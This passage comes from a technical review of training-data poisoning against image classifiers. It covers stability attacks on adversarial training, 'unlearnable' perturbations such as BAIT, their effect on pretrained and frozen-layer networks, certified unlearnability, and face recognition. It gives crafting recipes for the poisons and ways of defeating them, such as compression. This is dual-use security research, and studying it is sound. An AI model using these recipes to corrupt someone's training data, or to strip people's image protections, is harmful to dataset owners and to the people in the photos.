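|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | (0.98, 0, …) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Strengthened | 0.02 | (1, 0.01, …) | >99.99% | 0.1% |
| Strengthened | 0.025 | (0.995, 0.005, …) | >99.99% | 11.6% |
| Strengthened | 0.028 | (0.992, 0.002, …) | >99.99% | 85.6% |
| Strengthened | 0.03 | (0.99, 0, …) | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Tao and colleagues prove that the victim needs a defence budget of ε + η, here 0.03, to drop the weak features, and that any smaller budget leaves some weight on all of them. In the table, this weight shrinks steadily as the budget grows, so a victim whose budget is slightly too small still recovers most of the robustness.

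Testing on held-out poisoned data would hide the failure. That data also has means of 1.02 and 0.03, so an attack with budget 0.02 only brings them back to 1 and 0.01. The victim's robust accuracy then appears nearly perfect. The poisoned images make a bad model look good, like the hypocritical test images that Tao and colleagues described in 2020.

A small gap between training and held-out performance doesn't rule out poisoning either. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) derive a bound on this gap for adversarial risk, and the bound depends on the data distribution. They use it to explain that the gap shrinks under stability attacks because the poisoned data is easier to classify robustly.

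### Why the opposite perturbation is harmless

Moving every feature by ε away from the correct label gives the weak features in the example means of −0.01. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 drops them, as with the reversed features earlier, and the victim ends up with the robust classifier.

The asymmetry arises because a perturbation of size ε against the label first has to cancel a weak feature's natural mean, η. The resulting mean has size |η − ε|, which is within a defence budget of ε whenever ε ≥ η/2. A perturbation towards the label adds to the natural mean, giving η + ε, which always exceeds that budget.

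### Twice the poison budget

For any data and any poison of size at most ε, adversarial training with radius 2ε minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial risk at radius ε on the clean training images. If ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε, the triangle inequality gives ‖ξ − δᵢ‖ ≤ ‖ξ‖ + ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ 2ε. Every point that a test-time attacker could reach from the clean image xᵢ is therefore within 2ε of the poisoned image xᵢ + δᵢ, so

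max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + ξ, yᵢ) ≤ max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ 2ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ + ξ, yᵢ).

Averaging over the images gives the bound. Tao and colleagues describe a budget of 2ε as sufficient to ensure robustness at ε, but this holds only if training reaches a low adversarial risk at 2ε. Even then, it holds only for the training images unless the model also generalizes.

On CIFAR-10, twice the usual poison budget is 16/255. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training has trouble converging at this radius. Tao and colleagues also point out that training with large budgets can require many more examples, and that searching for a good budget is slow because each candidate needs its own adversarial training run.

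A large budget also discards useful features if the data is clean. In the Gaussian model, training on strengthened data with a budget of 2ε gives exactly the same classifier as training on clean data with a budget of ε. On clean data, however, a budget of 2ε discards features with means between ε and 2ε, which would have survived a test-time attack of size ε. A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to choose between these risks.

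### Strengthening brittle features in images

The attack on images follows the same idea:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-18 on clean data for 10 passes, with a radius of only 2/255.
2. Freeze it and run 100 PGD steps on each training image, within 8/255, to lower the loss on the true label.
3. Release the perturbed images with their true labels.

The result is a hypocritical perturbation. Earlier hypocritical poisons used a crafting model trained in the standard way, but Tao and colleagues found that a slightly robust one made the attack much stronger. Of the crafting radii they tried, 2/255 lowered the victim's robust accuracy the most.

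The idea comes from the Gaussian model, where the poisoner gets the direction of the shift from the ordinary classifier. The weak features that this classifier uses can withstand any perturbation smaller than η. A standard deep network has almost no resistance to perturbations, so it needs some adversarial training to resemble the classifier in the theory.

The crafting radius probably determines which features the poison strengthens. A standard crafting model relies on patterns so brittle that the victim's adversarial training at 8/255 may remove them even after the poison has strengthened them. A crafting model trained at 8/255 relies mainly on robust features, which the victim should use anyway. One trained at 2/255 can still use features that, once strengthened, survive the victim's training but are too weak to withstand an 8/255 attack on a clean test image.

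### Higher accuracy, lower robustness

The table shows how adversarially trained ResNet-18s performed on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The poison, the defence and the test-time attack all had a budget of 8/255.

| Poison | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| DeepConfuse | 81.25% | 44.79% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| NTGA | 82.99% | 45.36% |
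| Adversarial poison | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 85.63% | 33.09% |
| Hypocritical, slightly robust crafting model | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| The same, averaged over random crops and flips | 87.60% | 32.79% |

Adversarial training removes nearly all of the four older poisons' effect on both clean accuracy and robustness. The hypocritical poison raises clean accuracy by almost six points but reduces the network's robust accuracy by about a quarter of its value.

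Tao and colleagues claim that their attack is reliably more effective than robust error-minimizing noise. The last row supports this only weakly, since the difference of 0.3 points is within the variation between runs. Robust error-minimizing noise also did more damage under two of the other test-time attacks. The practical advantage of the hypocritical poison is speed, as it took 36 minutes to make, compared with 22.5 hours for robust error-minimizing noise.

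The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For comparison, Tao and colleagues used the same slightly robust crafting model to make perturbations that raise the loss.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy: no poison → loss-lowering | AutoAttack: no poison | AutoAttack: loss-raising | AutoAttack: loss-lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% | 42.48% | 35.43% |
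| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 24.30% | 22.71% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 18.54% | 16.83% | 12.53% |

Lowering the loss does more harm in every case, as the theory predicts. But raising it also does harm on real images, and on SVHN it reduces robust accuracy by eight points.

The poison also works on other architectures. For five networks besides the one used to generate it, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 12 to 14 points, while clean accuracy rose by 3 to 10.

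These victim models are not very robust by current standards. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same budget, and the experiments don't show how much robust accuracy a model like that would lose to poisoning.

The attack is hardest to detect when the victim trains adversarially. With standard training, the poison lowered clean accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%, which a test on clean images would reveal. A victim who trains adversarially can discover the damage only by attacking the model on trusted clean images, and must also know that 35% accuracy under attack is poor.

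### What the poisoned networks learn

Tao and colleagues repeated the random-target version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment to check that the victim models rely more on non-robust features. They made the perturbations with two adversarially trained networks, one trained on clean data and the other on hypocritically perturbed data.

A new network trained on the relabelled images correctly classified 27.46% of clean test images when the perturbations came from the clean-trained model, and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned one. The second figure is close to the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with an ordinary classifier. In this respect, the poison made an adversarially trained network behave much more like one without adversarial training.

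Random target classes let some robust signal leak into the perturbations, so neither figure measures non-robust features alone. But leakage is unlikely to explain the difference. The clean-trained model depends more on robust features, so its perturbations should contain more of them, yet the new network learned less from them.

This also explains why clean accuracy rises. The poison makes useful but brittle features look reliable during training, so the victim model keeps them and loses the robustness that the training was meant to provide.

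### How much a larger defence budget restores

Raising the defence budget to 14/255 restored robustness on the poisoned CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.44% to 48.63%, slightly above the 46.99% of the network trained on clean data at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00%, about two points below that of the clean-trained network. TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training, recovered nearly as much robustness with budgets of 12/255 and 14/255.

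The best defence budgets were therefore 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison's, between the minimum of ε and the safe value of 2ε. Tao and colleagues found them by measuring robustness on clean test images, so a defender who has only poisoned data couldn't repeat the search. Data augmentation helped less. The best of the four methods they tried, Gaussian smoothing, raised AutoAttack accuracy only to 40.07% with the defence budget kept at 8/255.

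The poisoner also has to perturb almost the whole dataset. The next table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD when part of the training data was clean.

| Clean share of the data | Clean part alone | Clean part plus poisoned rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.65% | 41.51% |
| 20% | 37.99% | 43.66% |
| 40% | 44.95% | 46.98% |
| 80% | 49.78% | 50.56% |

The figure was 50.63% with entirely clean data, and the poison lowered it by less than four points when 40% of the images were clean. Adding the poisoned images improved robustness in every case, so a victim with some clean data would get a more robust model by keeping them.

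An attacker with a narrower goal may need to perturb only a small part of the data. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a clean-label attack on adversarial training that alters a small fraction of the training images to control the model's prediction on one chosen input.

### Other attacks on robustness

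Larger perturbations can remove almost all robustness. With a poison budget of 32/255, the inducing noise of Wang and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.71% to 0.57%. Ordinary error-minimizing noise reduced this accuracy to 13.34% at the same budget, but had no real effect at 8/255. Both poisons also lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points, which a victim would be much more likely to notice than a rise in clean accuracy to 88%.

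An earlier attack targeted certified robustness, where a proof guarantees that no perturbation within some radius changes the answer. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under noise of standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

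(σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

For σ = 0.25, class probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32, and 60% and 40% give 0.06. The poisoner tries to minimize the average radius for one class. Similar probabilities lower the average, and so do misclassified images, which count as a radius of zero.

Mehra and colleagues perturbed the training images of one CIFAR-10 class, ships, by up to about 8/255. When the victim trained a model on noisy copies of the images, its average certified radius on clean ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06. Much of this drop came from misclassified ships, since accuracy on the class fell from 85.76% to 26.84%. Among correctly classified ships, the average radius fell from about 0.61 to 0.22.

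Results were closer to a stability attack when the victim used MACER, which trains a network to enlarge the certified radius directly. The average certified radius fell from 0.59 to 0.38, and accuracy fell from 83.84% to 72.41%. The certificates remain valid after poisoning, so a victim who computes them on clean images can see that the radii have shrunk.

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, tried to make standard networks even more fragile than they already are. For a small change ξ to an image,

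L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·ξ + ½·ξᵀHξ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values. If H has large entries, the loss can be low at x and high very close by. The poisoner alternates between training a crafting model on clean and poisoned images and adjusting the perturbations to keep its loss low while enlarging H. Computing H for one CIFAR-10 image takes about 8 seconds, so He and colleagues use the length of Hv for a vector v instead, which takes 0.008 seconds.

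The poison budget was only 3/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy of 72%, but the average perturbation needed to fool it fell from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where a VGG-16's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 75% and its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise fell from 80% to 45%.

He and colleagues report that adversarial training hardly helped. The single-step FGSM perturbation needed to fool the poisoned VGG-16 grew from 0.58% to 0.71% of the image's largest value, compared with 1.86% for a standard network trained on clean data. Penalizing curvature during training raised the needed perturbation to 1.72%. If the adversarial training result is confirmed, this poison is harder to remove than that of Tao and colleagues, despite its smaller budget. The result needs independent confirmation because the ResNet-18 that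 He and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached only 81% accuracy, while most other groups get about 95%.

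## What data must withstand to count as unlearnable

Nearly every poison described so far has a known countermeasure, yet researchers call the poisoned images "unlearnable". The word can stand for three different claims:

1. Networks trained on the data with one particular recipe do badly on clean images.
2. The data add nothing to the clean data a trainer already has.
3. No feasible way of training can extract what the images show.

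Huang and colleagues use the word "unexploitable" in their title and define unlearnable data as data that leave a network no better than random guessing, but they don't specify which networks or training methods. Li, Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that the perturbations effectively nullify the value of stolen data. The usual experiment trains a ResNet-18 from random weights on a fully perturbed dataset, so it supports only a claim about that training recipe.

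Whether data counts as unlearnable can depend on the architecture. On SVHN, where guessing gives about 10% accuracy, sample-wise error-minimizing noise left a ResNet-18 with 8.22% and a VGG-11 with 35.91%.

### What protected images add to clean ones

A scraper will usually have some clean images as well, because only some people protect theirs. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of protected images, and compared each with a network trained on the clean share alone.

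| Share protected | Clean part alone | Plus sample-wise protected images | Plus class-wise protected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |

The mixed dataset gives good accuracy in every row, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from the clean images. Huang and colleagues therefore reasonably argue that the high accuracy doesn't mean the noise has failed.

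The protected images still improve accuracy. When 80% of the images are protected, adding the 40,000 sample-wise protected images to the 10,000 clean ones raises accuracy by 2.55 points. Adding 10,000 more clean images instead raises it by 5.47 points. By a rough interpolation, the 40,000 protected images help less than 5,000 additional clean ones would.

Fowl and colleagues made the same comparison with adversarial poisons at 8/255.

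| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, plus poisons | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, plus poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

They conclude that a victim would do just as well to discard the poisons. This is true when at least half of the data is clean, in which case the poisons even lower accuracy slightly. But when only a tenth is clean, the poisons raise accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet.

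These comparisons all use standard training. Fu and colleagues found that under adversarial training, adding protected images to a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 can raise accuracy by almost nine points. The claim that protected images add nothing therefore also depends on the training method, though it is a stricter standard than low accuracy on a fully perturbed dataset.

### One protected class

Protection works better when the trainer has no clean images of the protected subject. Huang and colleagues added noise to all the training images of birds in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. With class-wise noise, the network misclassified almost all clean test birds. Sample-wise noise was less effective. The network still recognized the other classes about as well as before and didn't start mislabeling them as birds.

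The network presumably relied on the noise, as in Yu and colleagues' test with one perturbed class, and clean birds lack that noise. The same happened when Huang and colleagues protected four classes (airplanes, cars, ships and trucks) with noise computed on ImageNet.

Someone can therefore hide a class from a network trained in the standard way only by perturbing every photograph of it, because the network learns the class from the photographs left unperturbed. For a private person, those would include older pictures and ones that friends post.

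### Protected faces

Huang and colleagues also tested face recognition, with 50 protected people among 10,575. They computed the noise from photographs of 100 celebrities in a different dataset. The trained network identified the 50 people in clean photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reached 8% in the same test, but they relied on a crafting model trained on the victim's own face dataset.

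In face verification, a different task, the system extracts features from two photographs and decides that they show the same person if the features are similar enough. On this task, the network trained with the 50 protected people still performed well on them, though somewhat worse than on other people.

The difference arises because the other 10,525 people's photographs teach the network which features distinguish faces in general, and those features also work for someone whose own photographs taught it nothing. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good feature extractor. Verification collapsed only when they perturbed the whole dataset. The probability that a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is chance.

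This seriously limits protection for individuals, because a company that compares faces needs a photograph of the person it is looking for but doesn't need to have trained on that person.

### Victims that start from a pretrained model

Few people now train an image classifier from random weights if they can fine-tune a network already trained on a large dataset. To test what this does to protected data, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10.

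The table compares the results with training from random weights. It includes two perturbations not discussed earlier. Transferable unlearnable examples (2023) are meant to keep working when the learning method changes, and game unlearnable examples (2024) are made by treating the protector and the trainer as players in a game. BAIT is the method Li, Xu and colleagues propose.

| Perturbation | Random weights | ImageNet-pretrained |
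|---|---|---|
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Fine-tuning on clean images gave 84.10% accuracy, so the transferable examples lowered the pretrained network's accuracy by less than two points. Even on the game examples, which look like an exception, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%. Pretrained vision transformers resisted the perturbations even better, reaching over 90% on the transferable examples.

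The clean accuracy of 84.10% is low, since a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on clean CIFAR-10 usually reaches about 95%. Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned with a small learning rate, which may have kept the network close to its pretrained features and made the noise easier to resist. The size of the effect could differ under other settings.

Pretraining also changes how much accuracy protected images add when combined with clean ones. With a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone, the pretrained network reached 67.57%. Adding the other nine tenths with error-minimizing noise raised this to 77.28%, and adding them as transferable unlearnable examples raised it to 82.97%. The latter gain of 15 points is most of what the clean images would have added, though Li, Xu and colleagues call the gains from protected data small.

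To check that the pretrained weights were responsible, they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones step by step, and accuracy fell as they did so. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training, which they link to performance, citing *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025). On error-minimizing noise, the parameters of a randomly initialized network moved little. Those of the pretrained network moved about as far as on clean data, and its accuracy on clean test images rose at the same time.

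The noise probably works because a network with random weights learns the planted pattern more easily than the features that distinguish cats from ships. A pretrained network already has features that nearly separate the two classes, so the pattern no longer has this advantage.

### BAIT

BAIT stands for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets". It tries to make noise strong enough to override what a pretrained network already recognizes. Each class j has one shared perturbation δ⁽ʲ⁾, and the poisoner solves

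min over δ of E[ L(θ\*(δ), x + δ⁽ʲ⁾, j) ], for images x of a different class i,

where θ\*(δ) minimizes E[ L(θ, x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾, i) ]. In practice, each round goes as follows.

1. Add to every image the noise of its own class, and train a copy of the pretrained crafting model for one step on the true labels.
2. Add the noise of a wrong class j to the clean images instead, and adjust that noise so that the copy predicts j.
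3. Train the crafting model itself for one step on images with the noise of their own class.

The truck noise therefore has to make a network classify a visible cat as a truck, even though the network has just been trained to recognize cats. Ordinary error-minimizing noise never has to compete with the image, because it always supports the true label. The wrong labels are used only during crafting, and the released cat images carry cat noise and the label "cat".

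The choice of wrong class affects accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues begin with the wrong class to which the model assigns the highest probability, then use random wrong classes, and end with the one assigned the lowest. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 14.40% accuracy with all three stages and 23.68% with only the first.

BAIT's new objective seems to matter more than its pretrained crafting model. The victim still reached 59.84% accuracy when ordinary error-minimizing noise was crafted with a pretrained model. On CIFAR-100, BAIT worked almost as well with a randomly initialized crafting model (22.83% accuracy) as with a pretrained one (20.77%).

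BAIT's noise is probably an arbitrary shortcut rather than a set of features from natural images. A victim model trained on it from random weights scores almost exactly at chance, and the crafting model's accuracy on clean images falls towards chance as the noise improves.

It is the strongest of these methods against pretrained networks, but it doesn't make the data unlearnable for every trainer. The 20.77% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about twenty times chance. JPEG compression at quality 10 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. Li, Xu and colleagues discount this result because such compression visibly damages the images, but a scraper who wants a working classifier has no reason to care how the training images look. The trainer does need very strong compression, since accuracy was only 27.48% at quality 20.

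The BAIT paper doesn't report a test against adversarial training. The bound on clean error applies to BAIT as to any perturbation within 8/255. Like all class-wise noise, BAIT's noise is also easy to remove once a single original image leaks.

### Frozen layers and channel-level perturbations

Fine-tuning often leaves some layers unchanged. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests which layers matter by freezing different blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18, which has four blocks. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

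| Training data | Random weights, nothing frozen | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early layers barely reduces accuracy on clean data but undoes much of the protection. Li, Xu and colleagues independently found the same tendency. Freezing an early block raised accuracy on several perturbations, while freezing a late one lowered it.

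Wang, Ni and colleagues explain this as filtering. Early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to coarse structure, but most of the planted noise is relatively fine. In the first two blocks, the features of a perturbed image were nearly identical to those of the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. When the early layers can't change, they can't learn to detect the noise, so little of it reaches the later layers.

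Pretrained layers filter out noise that nobody designed for them, but ordinary adversarial examples pass through easily. Consistent with this, perturbations computed with the victim's exact pretrained weights held accuracy down to 28%, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the weights differed. A protector rarely knows which weights a scraper will download.

Their own method, shallow semantic camouflage, tries to get noise through the early layers without knowing the weights. While training the crafting model on perturbed images, it adds the penalty

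λ · ‖ Gram(g(x + δ)) − Gram(g_ref(x)) ‖²,

where g computes the crafting model's early features and g_ref those of a fixed reference network. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of feature channels is active together, regardless of where in the image. The penalty pushes the crafting model to process perturbed images in the way the reference network processes clean ones. The noise is then adjusted to lower this constrained model's classification loss, so the penalty affects the noise only indirectly.

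With Wang, Ni and colleagues' noise on CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy was 12.34% from random weights and 32.96% with ImageNet pretraining and frozen early layers. With the best competing method, accuracy in the pretrained case was 46.88%. They also built a harder test, in which pretraining forces the early layers to predict the class by themselves. In the most extreme version of this test, accuracy was 55.29% with their noise and 80.57% with error-minimizing noise.

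The method slows the loss of protection without preventing it. We can't tell how it compares with BAIT, because neither group tested the other's method and they fine-tuned their networks differently.

### Training without labels

A scraper can also learn features without using the labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features and different images different features. A pattern that predicts the label does not directly help with this, so it is not obvious why noise designed for classifiers should fool such a network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that non-robust features useful to a classifier are hardly usable in self-supervised learning.

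Researchers have therefore designed some attacks for contrastive learning and others for both supervised and contrastive learning. Zhang and colleagues list transferable unlearnable examples among the methods that address a switch between the two, but these examples had almost no effect on a fine-tuned ResNet-18. Resistance to one change in training therefore seems to be weak evidence of resistance to another.

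### What a certificate covers

Testing training recipes one by one can't prove that none will work. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead derives an upper limit, called (q, η)-learnability, on how well a whole set of networks can perform.

The calculation starts from a surrogate, a network trained on the protected data. Suppose we randomly change its parameters many times and measure each variant's accuracy on clean data. The q-quantile is the accuracy that a share q of the variants don't exceed. With high probability, the certificate gives an upper bound on this quantile for every network whose parameters lie within a distance η of the surrogate's.

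The mathematics resembles randomized smoothing, with noise on the parameters instead of the image. If the random changes are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then moving the starting network by at most η gives

quantile q around the moved network ≤ quantile Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ ) around the surrogate.

With q = 0.9 and η = σ, the right-hand quantile is 0.989. So if 98.9% of the surrogate's variants have at most 15% accuracy, then so do at least 90% of the variants of any network within distance σ. Raising q or η covers more networks but gives a higher, less reassuring limit, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without both values.

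The certificate doesn't cover many of the networks that could be trained on the data. Two networks of the same architecture trained from different random weights usually end up with very different parameters, a pretrained network starts from other weights, and a different architecture has a different set of parameters altogether. Even among variants close to the surrogate, a share 1 − q can do well without violating the certificate. Random changes may rarely produce one of these variants, but gradient descent could still find one because it doesn't search at random.

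Wang, Xue and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this kind of weakness. The attacker starts with a network trained on unlearnable examples and recovers a useful classifier by making small changes to its weights, using gradient descent on 5% to 10% as much clean data. That much clean data is valuable by itself, but the attack still shows that a useless network's weights can be close to those of a useful one.

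They also use the certificate to craft better noise, which lowers the certified limit and makes the recovery attack harder. Experiments support their protection against networks outside the certified set but don't guarantee it, and they hope to enlarge that set in future work.

No published perturbation comes close to defeating every feasible learner. People can still recognize what the images show, so the perturbations don't remove that information. On CIFAR-10, UEraser undid most of the damage from all nine poisons in APBench, and stronger compression defeats newer perturbations such as BAIT.

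### False security and the cost of scraping

One objection to these tools is that they could leave people worse off, because someone who believes a photograph is unlearnable may publish it when they would otherwise have kept it private. The photograph is then exposed to any countermeasure found later. For example, Huang and colleagues published error-minimizing noise in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues cite work from the same year that weakened it with greyscale conversion and augmentation.

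Imperfect protection can still be useful if the extra work of defeating it might deter a scraper. This is plausible when few people use the perturbation, because a company that collects millions of faces has little reason to change its training for 50 people. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, the 50 people whose photos were perturbed did become much harder to recognize.

How much extra compute a scraper needs to overcome the perturbation depends on the countermeasure. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, but JPEG compression takes almost none. Starting from a pretrained network usually reduces the compute needed for training, so a scraper may get past the protection without trying to. The argument that perturbations protect data by increasing the compute needed to learn from it is strongest for large images that have no suitable pretrained model, since the defences in APBench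 worked much less well against error-minimizing noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The objection is therefore right that "unlearnable" is too strong a word, but the reply is right that the tools can still have some value. A protector could honestly claim that a perturbation currently hinders certain kinds of training. Little evidence shows whether the tools work against actual scrapers. Zhang and colleagues classify 48 training-time protections and credit three with tests on systems or people outside the researchers' control, and none with sustained use.

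### Segmentation, image generators and text

Noise made for classification has uneven effects on other visual tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues added BAIT noise computed on CIFAR-10 to the training images for a segmentation task, where a network marks which pixels belong to each object. The overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 84.4% to 60.4% for birds, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles.

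For image generators, tools such as Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth perturb pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them imitates a style or a person badly, but this doesn't show that they work by the same mechanism as poisons for classifiers. The evidence for planted features and shortcuts in classifiers comes from relabelling images and from patterns that predict a class, and a generator has no class label to predict. The most similar method is for models that learn from captioned images. It combines image noise with trigger words in the text, so the caption could serve as the label. Li, Chen and colleagues mention extensions to text alone, but text has no direct equivalent of shifting every colour value by 8/255, because changing a word is a discrete and visible edit. The 2006 worm shows that planted strings can mislead a simple learner, which makes shortcuts in text plausible, but it doesn't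 show that non-robust features explain how to poison a language model.
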